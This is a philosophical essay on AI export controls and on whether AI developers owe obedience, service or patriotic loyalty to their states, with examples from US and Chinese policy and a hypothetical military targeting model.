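The ban also has to deny the rival something. If Anthropic's results are right, a Chinese model could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so withholding it would deny the rival nothing. A ban might still deny the rival more advanced abilities. When British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gained full control in none of 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in about twenty. Even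 a useful ban can have drawbacks. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home.

Fairness to the rival's own people also matters. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to probe Chinese networks at about the time the government was withholding it from China. A nurse in Wuhan could reasonably doubt that the government was withholding it to prevent cyberattacks. A state may be entitled to an advantage over a dangerous rival, but it has to justify that advantage by explaining what it will do with it. The danger of the tool is also a reason for the state not to use it.

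### Ordinary benefits

Most people use frontier AI for ordinary tasks such as writing reports or fixing spreadsheets. On Nagel's view, a country that grows rich from such uses doesn't owe foreigners a share as a matter of justice. It may spend its tax revenue on its own schools first, and a fund that pays dividends only to Americans would be no worse in this respect than Alaska's, which pays only Alaska residents.

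National priority can justify spending on citizens, but not taking opportunities away from foreigners so that citizens stay ahead. A parent may pay her own child's school fees and not the neighbour's, but she may not bar the neighbour's child from a school that would gladly take him. If Anthropic wants to sell and a firm in Lyon wants to buy, an export ban takes an opportunity from both. The weakest reason for a denial claim is to preserve long-term economic advantages, even at a cost to allies, which Fried describes as part of the aim of American policy.

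If there aren't enough chips to serve everyone, a government might reasonably ask that its own hospitals come first, just as many governments put their own citizens first for vaccines in 2021. Cosmopolitans would still object if it put its citizens' holiday planning ahead of foreign hospitals. If developers owe something to the people whose writing they used as training data, as Sanders argues, they owe it to Kenyans and Koreans as much as to Americans, though probably as payment to authors rather than as a right to the model.

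### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government made a similar claim when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding forty technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that regulators had already asked leading companies how to keep advanced technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands.

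The ban on models trained on sensitive data comes closest to the argument from natural resources, because it is based on where the data came from. It is more convincing as a security measure, since a model can reveal some of what it learned and a state has good reason to keep its defence records from leaking.

The draft would also be easier on ordinary foreign users than the American directive. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A firm in Lyon could therefore keep sending questions to a model in China, though Beijing could end that access with a later rule.

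China's procedure was better in that its ministries published their categories as a draft and said what the controls were for, whereas Lutnick sent one company an unannounced letter. But an American company or customer can challenge Lutnick in an independent court, and American voters can remove the president who appointed him. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove their rulers, so on Christiano's account the ministries' orders lack democratic authority even at home.

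Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Chinese officials say the revision isn't directed at any country. Even if it were, American officials could hardly object on principle. Anyone who thinks Washington may withhold Fable because Anthropic is in California has to grant Beijing the same right over a company in Hangzhou.

### Control by several states

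If no single state has a good claim to decide for everyone, several might decide together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly with companies. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or by big technology companies.

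An alliance led by Washington would give more people a say, but it would still leave out most of the people its models affect. The chip agreement would also divide countries much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. That treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others promise not to build any, in return for help with nuclear energy and a commitment to negotiate disarmament. Countries that signed the treaty at least agreed to its terms, but a country would lose its supply of chips even if it rejected the chip agreement.

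The members would then have to agree on a voting rule. Suppose one country has 330 million people and pays 80 per cent of the costs, while four others have 50 million people each and pay 5 per cent each. With one vote per country, the four can outvote the largest, although together they have only 38 per cent of the people and pay 20 per cent of the costs. If votes are allocated by population, the largest country has 62 per cent of them, and if they are allocated by contribution it has 80 per cent, so it wins every majority vote under either rule. Requiring unanimity gives each member a veto, which could be disastrous when a model has to be shut down within hours.

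Earlier negotiators failed to solve a similar problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused to trust the United States. States that lack frontier models would have the same reason to distrust a project whose leading member could withdraw and keep the weights.

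Joint control would also put officials further from the voters who are supposed to control them. A Danish voter who disliked one of the project's decisions could only vote against her own government, which would be one of many members. An international court and outside inspectors would help if the members obeyed them.

A less ambitious change would leave each state in charge of its own developers but require it to justify withholding what they build. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, proposes agreements in which sharing is the default and restrictions apply only where security specifically requires them. Countries that accepted more transparency would get more advanced technology. Under such an agreement, Lutnick would have needed a reason to cut off Britain in particular. But someone other than the withholding state would have to judge that reason, and powerful governments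 rarely accept outside judgment on security.

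## Whether developers have a duty to obey and to serve

Hegseth's accusation of betrayal makes sense only if a developer owes its country more than it has promised and more than the law requires. A developer could have three duties to its own state: to obey valid laws, such as an export order with a proper legal basis; to avoid harming the country, for instance by guarding its model against foreign thieves; and to volunteer help that no law requires. Most of the disputes of 2026 were about the third duty, since refusing to sell to an army doesn't usually harm it unless it already depends on the supplier.

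Philosophers have written mostly about the duty to obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "civic duty" for citizens' other duties, which might include voting, giving blood, or buying government bonds in a crisis. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, prefers a broader account of political obligation, which includes doing one's share in the country's defence whether or not the law requires it. On either usage, a duty to help needs its own argument, because someone can obey every law without ever volunteering for anything.

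Neither kind of obligation settles what a person should do. Simmons imagines a doctor who has promised to speak at a dinner and then hears that an epidemic has struck a nearby town. The doctor still has an obligation to speak, but ought to go to the town. Likewise, a developer could be right not to help the army despite having an obligation to do so.

### Fair play

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people limit their own freedom under common rules for a joint purpose, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. For example, if the households of a village take turns repairing a sea wall, a household that skips its turn takes advantage of the others even if the wall holds.

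Nozick's objection to making people pay for unrequested books applies here too. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public entertainment system and assigns each adult a day to run it. He thought a resident who has sometimes enjoyed the programmes doesn't have to give up her day, because she never agreed to take part.

George Klosko, the main defender of fair play, replies that entertainment isn't important enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks people owe a contribution even to a scheme they never joined if its benefits are worth the effort, they can hardly live well without them, and the benefits and burdens are shared fairly. Defence seems to meet the first two conditions. Simmons answers that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it, and nobody can turn down national defence. He adds that most people think they buy such benefits from the government with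 their taxes.

His answer works less well for companies. The imagined company's founders chose its home country, and the company sues in that country's courts and calls the police when somebody hacks it. It has accepted the state's protection more deliberately than most people born there.

But a developer owes only its fair share, and legislatures mostly divide the cost of defence through taxes. Suppose defence costs $900 billion a year, and a developer and a supermarket chain each pay a thousandth of it, or $900 million. If the army then demands the developer's model on the army's terms, it asks the developer for a second contribution that it doesn't ask of the supermarket chain.

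Sometimes only a few people can provide what everyone needs. If a flood cuts off a town and one woman owns the only ferry, she may well have to sail, but the others should pay for her fuel and lost fares. In the same way, fair play could support a law requiring every developer with a suitable model to help repair hospital software for a reasonable fee. Fair play gives much less support to Hegseth's demand, because the duty Hart describes is to follow the rules of the joint enterprise, and no American rule required developers to sell to the army without restrictions.

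### Gratitude

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison after an Athenian jury has condemned him to death. One of his reasons is that he owes his birth, upbringing and education to the laws of Athens, and so should obey them as a son should obey his father.

The philosopher A. D. M. Walker developed a modern version of the argument from gratitude, which Klosko (1991) sets out and criticises in *Four Arguments Against Political Obligations from Gratitude*. Walker thinks a grateful person must avoid acting against her benefactor's interests, as well as say thank you. He argues that grateful citizens therefore obey the law, since breaking it damages the state's interests.

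Klosko finds this too vague. One person's unpaid taxes make no noticeable difference to a government that spends trillions. If citizens must avoid even unnoticeable damage, they shouldn't tell jokes about the vice-president, because jokes might weaken respect for the office. If only noticeable damage counts, they are free to stop paying tax. Walker tries to avoid this problem by counting the damage done by everyone who breaks the same law, but Klosko doubts that one person is responsible for all of it.

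He also thinks debts of gratitude are usually too weak to require heavy sacrifices. How much someone owes depends on the benefactor's effort and motives as well as the size of the benefit. A family owes far more to a passer-by who saves them by running into their burning house than to one who saves them by phoning the fire brigade. American agencies funded early computer research with taxpayers' money, largely to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. They weren't making a sacrifice for the people who would found AI companies decades later.

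Vagueness is less of a problem for a duty to help than for a duty to obey, because a law requires one particular act, whereas people can help in many ways. A founder who thinks that public universities made her company possible might reasonably feel that she owes the country something. But Simmons argued that a benefactor has no special right to decide what return is fitting. If a man pays for his neighbour's medical training, she should be glad to treat him when he is ill, but he can't insist that she prescribe him morphine. Similarly, a grateful developer could offer the army a model for translating documents and still refuse to let the army use it to choose targets.

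### Membership

Some obligations seem to come with a role. A son who won't visit his father in hospital can't excuse himself by saying that he never agreed to be a son. Ronald Dworkin and John Horton think citizenship is similar. Most people are born into their country, as they are into their family. Horton argues that the obligations are part of the relationship and need no further justification.

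Diane Jeske objects that family obligations depend on intimacy, while most citizens of a modern country are strangers to one another. Defenders reply that a political community can be valuable in a different way. They also have to explain why people don't owe obedience to a community that exploits them. Dworkin restricts the obligation to communities that treat all their members with equal concern. Horton restricts it to states that provide order and security and whose members identify with them. Critics say that the obligation then rests on the justice of the institutions, and that membership adds little.

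If membership does create obligations, their content depends on the community. Samuel Scheffler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says that members have reasons to do their share "as defined by the norms and ideals of the group itself". Americans expect one another to pay taxes and serve on juries, and in several wars they have accepted conscription. In peacetime they have generally let engineers choose their employers and companies choose their customers. Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, wants to change this. *The Technological Republic, in brief*, which the company published in 2026, says that national service "should be a universal duty". So far this is only a proposal, but if Americans adopted it, they could expect more of their engineers.

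Membership also leaves out many of the people who build frontier AI. A researcher from Toronto on a work visa is a member of a different political community. If membership gives her a duty to work on any country's defence, that country is probably Canada.

### Why this state?

Simmons holds that any account of political obligation must tie people to one particular state, which he calls the particularity requirement. He objects that the natural duty to support just institutions doesn't do this. If Estonia's institutions are as just as America's and its army is in greater danger, the natural duty seems to require an American developer to help Estonia first.

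Waldron replies that people who live side by side need common rules. That is a good reason for the imagined company to obey local law, just as a driver has to follow the rules of the road she is on, but it does little to settle whom the company should help.

Fair play doesn't clearly single out one state either. A developer's chips may come from Taiwan, which Taiwan's army protects, and its customers may rely on courts in Paris and Tokyo. If benefiting from a country's institutions created a duty to help its army, the developer would owe help to several armies, and their governments might disagree about how to use that help. The philosopher Robert Hughes, writing for the World Economic Forum (2015), argues that a company can have a moral obligation to follow socially important laws abroad, even where the authorities can't enforce them. If he is right, a company doesn't owe obedience mainly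 to its home state. Consent and membership better explain a special tie to one state, but neither shows that Anthropic had a duty to drop its limits, because it hadn't agreed to drop them and no accepted norm required it to.

### The debt of Silicon Valley

The best-known case for a duty to help comes from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska (2025), in *The Technological Republic*, argue that the "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Written out in steps, the argument is roughly:

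1. The American state made Silicon Valley's rise possible.
2. People who owe their success to such help owe something in return.
3. Silicon Valley's engineers haven't paid this debt.
4. The way to pay it is to help defend the nation.

The history behind the first premise is solid. According to Karp and Zamiska, factories in Santa Clara County built all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles for a time after the Second World War. The US Air Force supported an influential 1960 paper in which the psychologist Joseph Licklider imagined people and computers thinking together. But the state was also a customer that got the missiles it paid for, so this history doesn't by itself show that anyone was left in its debt.

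The second premise relies on gratitude or fair play and has the same weaknesses. It is also unclear to whom the debt is owed. Palantir writes of a moral debt to "the country", while the book says that the technology sector must support "the state". An engineer may owe a great deal to the country, including her teachers and the taxpayers who funded her laboratory, and still think that the present government's war will do those people no good. Palantir answers that Americans can argue about military action abroad while remaining "unflinching" in their commitment to the people they send. That is a good reason to supply armour to soldiers in a war one opposes, but a weaker reason to supply a weapon without which the government wouldn't have started the war.

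The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Karp and Zamiska write that engineers enjoy American protection but "are responsible for none of its costs". This can't be literally true, because engineers pay taxes. If an engineer pays $80,000 a year in federal tax and an eighth of federal spending goes on defence, she contributes $10,000 to defence. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, a review of their book in Liberties, describes a tacit bargain in which Americans left some clever eccentrics alone in the Santa Clara Valley and got an extraordinary set of new technologies in return. If that was the bargain, the engineers have already fulfilled at least part of their side by producing those technologies.

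Karp could reply that nobody can repay soldiers in money for risking their lives. But an engineer who writes targeting software in Palo Alto isn't risking her life either. If the unfairness is that only some people face danger, universal national service would do more to correct it than new software.

The fourth premise is too narrow even by the book's own standards. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) reports that the book also calls on companies to work with government on public health, schools, and law and order. Its authors admire a 1944 letter in which President Roosevelt asked how the lessons of wartime science could be useful in peacetime. A developer that gave every public hospital free use of a model that finds software flaws would surely be paying some of its debt.

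The strongest reply in defense of the duty is that rivals won't wait, and that better hospitals are of little use to a country that has lost a war. This may well be true, but it bases the duty on need rather than on a debt to the country. It applies just as much to a researcher who arrived from India last week and owes America nothing. It also depends on how badly the army needs a particular company.

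Even a real debt wouldn't entitle the creditor to set new terms. A bank that is owed a monthly payment can't demand the use of the borrower's car instead. Karp and Zamiska worried that AI companies might refuse military work altogether, but Anthropic was already doing such work and objected to only two uses.

The writer Tanner Greer, reviewing the book in *Book Notes* on scholarstage, accepts most of its description of Silicon Valley but complains that it never explains what gave earlier engineers their sense of duty, or how anyone could recreate it today. This omission matters for the argument because many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb joined out of fear that Germany would build one first, and didn't need to be told that they owed a debt. Palantir also profits when engineers feel obliged to work for armies. Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, acknowledges that his company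 "has a stake in this debate", which is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### What a company can owe

A person can feel grateful to her country, but it is less obvious that a company can owe anyone more than the law requires. An essay in HuffPost points out that a company acts through its managers and employees, who don't lose their moral obligations when they go to work. It adds that companies, like people, benefit from national defence.

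Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that some organisations are agents in their own right. They rely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose the imagined company will supply a model to the army only if the model is reliable and the army needs it. Its three directors vote as follows:

| Director | Is the model reliable? | Does the army need it? | Supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
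| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the company's three directors think the model is reliable, and most think the army needs it, but two vote against supplying it. If the company wants its decision to fit its stated reasons, it has to supply the model despite that vote. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members, and that a group can be responsible for a choice if it can understand what is at stake and control what it does.

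Even if a company can have duties, we still need to say which ones. Seven Pillars Institute's *Corporations, Moral Status of* quotes the view that corporations, like everyone else, must not harm others, but that their positive obligations depend on their purposes, legal status and circumstances.

One argument from legal status is that the state may ask companies for service in return for registration and limited liability. *Corporations are legitimate*, which draws on a 1979 law review article, argues instead that corporations are legitimate when they arise from the exercise of individual rights, since people who are free to make contracts are free to pool their money. This argument has some difficulty explaining limited liability, because a hospital wrecked by a company's model may never have signed a contract with the company. But even if incorporation is a favour from the state, other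 incorporated businesses, such as bakeries, receive it too. A legislature could make help with defence a condition of registering any company, but an official can't add that condition later for a single company that annoys her.

Directors also have duties to shareholders, but these seldom settle whether to accept a military contract, because there is usually more than one way to make money and courts give directors a lot of freedom to choose. Users have firmer claims because the company has made them promises about their data. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the public purpose in its charter, which is to benefit humanity rather than Americans in particular.

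A founder can't cancel a duty to obey the law by writing a conflicting commitment into a charter, just as a man can't avoid jury service by promising to take his son fishing. The burden of following a law doesn't excuse breaking it either. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, also by Hughes, draws on Kant's question of whether a person could endorse others doing the same thing. A developer that skips a compulsory safety test to launch first gains an advantage only if its rivals take the test, so it can't consistently want them to skip it too. Where no law applies and the company is deciding whom to help, its promises matter much more, because people should normally keep their promises before doing favours.

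TPM's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon* proposes that companies are responsible mainly to "the entire democratic constitutional order" and not to an administration. On this view, companies have a duty to warn the public, and Amodei may have served his country by publicly explaining why he refused. The view has the advantage of distinguishing the state from the officials who run it. But Hegseth would also say that he was defending the constitutional order, and a company isn't an impartial judge of what the constitution requires.

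### When the law demands secret help

Chinese law already requires much of the help that an American developer might volunteer. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires "any organization or citizen" to support and assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. The state promises to protect those who help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says that the law put existing practice into writing and made it clear that the intelligence agencies support Party rule. The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) also requires citizens to safeguard the country's "security, honor, and interests", which could cover almost anything.

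Suppose a developer in Hangzhou receives a secret order to copy the questions that a hospital in Lyon sends to the developer's model. The order may be legally valid, but *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* notes that a moral obligation to obey presupposes a legal system that deserves obedience.

Horton's account is the most favourable to the Chinese state, because the state provides order and security and many citizens identify with it. Dworkin's is less favourable, because a state that imprisons peaceful critics doesn't treat all its members with equal concern. Those critics can also deny that the state shares benefits and burdens fairly, as Klosko requires. An engineer in Hangzhou who is grateful for her schooling can help her teachers and neighbours in return without spying on a French hospital.

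She could still have strong reasons to help in some cases. When a state has a weaker general claim to obedience, whether she should help depends more on the particular task. If she discovers that foreign hackers are about to shut down Chinese hospitals, she should tell the authorities, because patients could die whoever governs them. But she has no duty to help the same authorities find a dissident's family if they ask.

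Secrecy makes the order harder to justify. Some secrecy is ordinary, as when a telephone company taps a murder suspect's line without telling him. The public knows such taps exist, a judge has approved this one, and the suspect can usually challenge the evidence at trial. The hospital in Lyon has no such protection, and the developer has to deceive a customer whose data it promised to keep private. The threat of prison may give an employee a good excuse for complying, but it doesn't give her a duty to comply.

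American officials make secret demands too. In 2007 Yahoo challenged orders to hand over foreign users' communications without individual warrants. It lost the following year in a court that sat in secret, and the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. But Yahoo got a hearing before independent judges, so there is more reason to obey the American orders than the one in Hangzhou.

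American officials often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, as a reason not to trust Chinese technology. A hospital in Lyon that accepts this reasoning would also have to distrust American developers if those developers came to believe they owed their government whatever help it asked for.

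## Whether patriotism can be a duty

Patriotism is love of one's country, with special concern for its good and that of its people. It goes beyond obedience because it concerns what a person cares about, and a law that makes an engineer help an intelligence agency can't make her care how her country fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) starts from a definition by the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who lists affection for the country, identification with it, special concern for its well-being and a willingness to make sacrifices for it. People who identify with a country feel proud of what it has done well and ashamed of its crimes.

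People might have a moral duty to be patriots, much as parents have a duty to care about their children. Kleingeld (2000), in *Kantian Patriotism*, complains that philosophers often don't make clear whether they think patriotism is permitted or required. In her view, only civic patriotism, attachment to a country's free institutions, is a duty. Whether patriotism is a duty matters to developers. If it is merely permitted, managers do nothing wrong whether or not they put their country first, and an official who calls them unpatriotic hasn't accused them of any wrong.

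### MacIntyre's argument

The American naval officer Stephen Decatur is supposed to have said "right or wrong, our country!" in a toast. *What Is Patriotism?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) suggests this may be the dominant view of what a patriot should say. Machiavelli similarly taught that when a country's safety is at stake, its citizens should ignore whether an act is just or cruel. Taken literally, this extreme patriotism puts the country above morality, so it can hardly be a moral duty.

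In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) set out a case for strong loyalty. He first distinguished patriotism from support for an ideal. During the First World War, the sociologist Émile Durkheim said that people should support France because it stood for civilisation, and Max Weber said much the same about Germany and *Kultur*. But people from any country can support civilisation, whereas a patriot values her country's achievements partly because they are her own country's.

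This seems to conflict with morality if acting morally means judging as any rational person would, whatever her nationality. Suppose two communities each need the same land to survive. Impartial morality counts every person in both communities equally, while patriotism tells each person to fight for their own side. MacIntyre described a different understanding of morality, on which loyalty to a community is part of being moral:

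1. People learn moral rules only in the form that a particular community gives them.
2. The rules are justified by the goods they make possible, and people enjoy those goods only in the life of particular communities.
3. People are easily tempted, so they need a community around them to keep them moral.
4. Someone cut off from her community is therefore likely to lose her grip on morality, so she can't treat loyalty to it as morality's rival.

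An example of the first premise is that many societies tell children to honour their parents but disagree about what honouring means and even what a father is.

If people need this loyalty to judge morally at all, some of it can't depend on how they judge their country. MacIntyre accepted that a patriot must permanently exempt "the nation conceived as a project" from criticism. By this he meant a shared undertaking that began in the past and that she has a responsibility to carry into the future. She may still criticise governments, leaders, policies and even forms of government. Adam von Trott, whom the Nazis executed after the attempt to kill Hitler in 1944, was a German patriot in this sense.

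Von Trott's patriotism also did harm. He wanted to replace Hitler without destroying the Germany founded in 1871, so he worked from inside and had to appear loyal, which unavoidably helped the Nazis. MacIntyre granted that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger". But he thought impartial morality is dangerous too, because an army needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first deciding for themselves whether their country's cause is right. In his view, a country full of consistent liberals would need people who rejected liberalism to defend it.

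In "Is Patriotism a Virtue?", MacIntyre said that he wouldn't offer good reasons for choosing either patriotism or liberal morality, and he concluded that each is right about the danger of the other. Philosophers still usually treat the lecture as a defence of patriotism.

Nathanson objects that MacIntyre's argument doesn't single out the nation. People may learn their morals from a family, a town or a church, and by the same reasoning they would owe that group their first loyalty. MacIntyre's best answer is that someone who doesn't see her life as part of her country's history won't understand which of its crimes she should help to make amends for. A family can't teach her that by itself. This answer gives a fair reason for the country to matter, but it doesn't show that the country should come first. It is also hard to apply to a researcher who learned her morals in Tehran and Toronto before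 she moved to San Francisco.

### Special concern within limits

Nathanson defends what he calls moderate patriotism, which is special concern for one's own country within moral limits that apply to everyone. A moderate patriot will fight for her country only if the war is just, and will withdraw support if the country falls too far below decent standards. Nathanson points out that the Ten Commandments are mostly impartial but also tell people to honour their own fathers and mothers. Marcia Baron, who holds a similar view, thinks it can be good for an American to put American interests first in some matters, provided a Cuban may equally put Cuban interests first.

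MacIntyre said that critics find moderate patriotism "emasculated", because it fails just when the country most needs help. But an affection can have limits without being weak. A father who would give his daughter a kidney but wouldn't steal one for her doesn't love her less than a father who would. Moderate patriotism can also require great sacrifices, including dying in a just war.

The political theorist George Kateb thinks it is a mistake to die for a country, which he calls an "abstraction". Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008) replies that he would have to explain why we admire parents who die for their children but not citizens who die for their country. Kateb could answer that a child is a particular person, but so is each person a soldier protects, even those she never meets.

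Igor Primoratz, who wrote the original encyclopedia entry, has a more serious objection. He thinks Nathanson and Baron may have shown only that moderate patriotism is harmless, which doesn't make it a duty. Andrew Mason has tried to supply the missing argument. He holds that citizenship is valuable in itself, because it gives people equal standing in a body that controls much of their lives, and that putting fellow citizens' needs first is part of being a citizen. Primoratz asks us to imagine someone who can save only one of two strangers in mortal danger, one of whom is a compatriot. Mason's view seems to imply that she has a duty to save the compatriot, which is hard to believe.

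Mason could reply that citizens owe one another priority only in some matters. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that a relationship may justify partiality only in particular contexts or for particular goods. A teacher, for instance, should give her own pupils more of her time, but not necessarily the first lifejackets on a sinking ferry. Perhaps citizens should put one another first when they pay for schools and pensions, but not in rescues. Limiting the duty in this way makes it more plausible, but someone still has to show that it covers weapons.

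Primoratz also denies that patriotism is admirable when it isn't a duty. Doctors Without Borders deserves admiration because it does far more than most people do to help anyone in need. A patriot, by contrast, chooses to help people because they belong to "my" country, and if "my" were enough to make a preference admirable, it would also make a preference for "my" race admirable.

### The comparison with racism

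Paul Gomberg developed the comparison between patriotism and racism in a 1990 article, "Patriotism Is Like Racism". According to Townley (2016), in the essay collection *Patriotism*, Gomberg objected to racial preferences because they entrench privilege and disadvantage, and suspected that patriotism also fails to produce the best results for everyone. Nathanson replied that racism includes a negative attitude to other races, whereas loyalty to one's own race need not. His example was Martin Luther King, whose special concern for Black Americans involved no wish to dominate anyone. A moderate patriot can have the same kind of concern for her country.

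But Gomberg's argument doesn't depend on hostility. A landlord who rents only to people of his own race may wish everyone else well, but if his race owns nearly all the housing in town, the others still have almost nowhere to live. By the same reasoning, special concern for compatriots does more harm in a powerful country than in a weak one. King was loyal to an oppressed people, so he is a poor model for patriots in the country with the strongest army.

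Nathanson can answer that moderate patriots must respect foreigners' rights, and that the landlord violates the rights of the people he turns away. This is a good answer, but it means we can't tell whether someone's patriotism is acceptable until we know what she owes foreigners.

Townley doubts that group loyalty explains King's commitment. King may have fought racism because he had suffered it and seen what it did to people around him, and a white friend who had seen it up close might have come to share his commitment. Similarly, perhaps people should pay special attention to the wrongs of the country they live in because they know it best. If so, a resident foreigner has much the same reason to do so as a citizen.

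### Caring about a country's moral record

Primoratz thinks one kind of patriotism, which he calls ethical, can be a duty. An ethical patriot wants her country to act justly at home and abroad, and to admit and make up for its past wrongs. She cares less about its wealth or power. In *Patriotism as an Ethical Position* (2004), published under the Croatian spelling Primorac, he gives three reasons for such concern. People can usually recognise and change immoral policies more easily in their own country than in a foreign one. They also share some responsibility for those policies if they accept the benefits. And citizens of a democracy share responsibility for what their government does on their behalf.

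MacIntyre would probably say that ethical patriotism is concern for justice, not for a country. Primoratz answers that an ethical patriot wants justice everywhere but regards her own country's moral record as partly hers. A German may feel ashamed of Nazi crimes in a way that a Brazilian doesn't, though both condemn them equally.

Primoratz's argument from benefits has the same difficulty as the argument from fair play, since people can't easily refuse what their country gives them. He relies partly on a benefit they can refuse, the sense of belonging and security that comes from identifying with a country, so his argument is stronger for people who already feel patriotic. The argument from democracy covers more people, but it leaves out an American developer's foreign researchers, who can't vote.

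A developer is responsible for what its own model does even if both arguments fail. If it supplies a model knowing that the army will use it to bomb the wrong houses, it contributes to the resulting deaths, and a foreign supplier would contribute just as much. Ethical patriotism gives the developer a reason to care about what the army does with other companies' models too.

### Whether patriots can see their country clearly

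The philosopher Simon Keller (2009) objects that patriotism corrupts people's beliefs. In *Against patriotism*, he admits that when an umpire rules against Geelong, his Australian football team, he tends to think the decision is wrong, even though he is sitting much farther from the play than the umpire. He thinks patriots treat evidence about their countries in a similar way.

A woman can love her father without thinking he is an especially good man, so bad news about him needn't threaten her loyalty. A patriot is likewise loyal because the country is hers, but Keller argues that she must also believe it deserves her loyalty. Costa (2011) explains in *The Fragility of Patriotism* that she must see this merit in something central to the country, such as its founding principles. She therefore has a motive to find merit whether or not it is there, and she can't admit this motive to herself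 and remain a patriot, which Keller calls bad faith.

Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, gives an example that would worry weapons testers. According to Paul Fussell, who fought in the Second World War, young American infantrymen typically believed that their tanks were better than anything the Germans could make. Only the brighter soldiers noticed that German tanks had better guns, and they had to explain this away.

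Callan nevertheless thinks that a patriot can avoid bad faith, because a country is distinct from its state. Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian authorities tortured in Tehran's Evin prison, consoled herself with the thought "I will still have Iran". She could think this without believing anything flattering about the Islamic Republic. Callan argues that her love of Iran is justified because tens of millions of people need just institutions to live decently, and they can reasonably hope to build them. On this view, a patriot needs hope for her country's future more than a high opinion of its past.

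Keller could reply that people can also deceive themselves about the future, and that hope often depends on a flattering history. Callan shows that patriots needn't deceive themselves, but Keller may still be right about how most of them think. In Sardoč and Keller's 2023 interview, *The trouble with patriotism*, Keller worries that patriotism leads people to make excuses for terrible crimes. Callan himself tells a story that supports this worry. The American poet Anthony Hecht saw soldiers in his company machine-gun German women and children carrying white flags. For the rest of the day, the men told one another that the women might have had bombs. Hecht said he lost every trace of his patriotism that morning.

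### A weapon that makes mistakes

Suppose the imagined company's country is at war, and the army wants to use the company's model to find missile launchers in satellite pictures. The law lets the army fire at whatever the model picks out. The engineers believe that the model will sometimes mistake a water tanker for a launcher, and that these errors will kill 120 more civilians in the enemy country over a year than the army's current methods would. By destroying launchers sooner, the model will also save 40 of the country's own people. The enemy is building the same kind of system.

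If every life counts equally, the model does more harm than good. Its benefits outweigh its harms only if each compatriot counts for more than three foreigners. Seth Lazar, who writes on the ethics of war, argues that duties to protect people close to us can sometimes override the rights of the people an army kills. *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants* (2009) rejects the view that soldiers should give more weight to accidental harm to their own civilians than to enemy civilians. Defenders of that view compare it to parents' preference for their children, but the comparison is weak here because a mother may not drive through a crowd of strangers to get her child to hospital.

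If the enemy's project leads to more attacks that only the company's model can prevent, the model might save 200 people instead of 40. It would then save more people than it killed even if every life counted equally, though many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. But if the model wouldn't stop the enemy's system, the enemy's project is no reason to deploy an equally unreliable model.

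An extreme patriot would supply the model at either figure. MacIntyre's patriot would ask whether the country's survival depends on her supplying it. If it doesn't, this is just another military policy that she may criticise. She might refuse by appealing to the country's own standards, as a German officer might once have said that German officers don't execute prisoners. If the country's survival is at stake, she may have to supply the model even though humanity as a whole would be worse off.

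A moderate patriot would look for a way to protect her compatriots without killing so many other people. In *Patriotism, War, and the Limits of Permissible Partiality* (2009), Nathanson treats the immunity of civilians as an absolute limit on what people may do for their country. He is discussing deliberate attacks, so the limit doesn't clearly settle what to do about mistakes that the army foresees but doesn't intend. A sensible moderate patriot would supply the model only once a person checked each target or the engineers had made it more reliable. If neither was possible in time and the model would save 200 people, her choice would be much harder.

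An ethical patriot would probably refuse to supply the model at the lower figure. She would also tell officials and legislators why the law was too permissive. If the army bought a similar system elsewhere, she would press it to investigate the deaths and compensate the families. She might still supply the model if the enemy was about to replace reasonably just institutions with a tyranny, because she cares about those institutions too.

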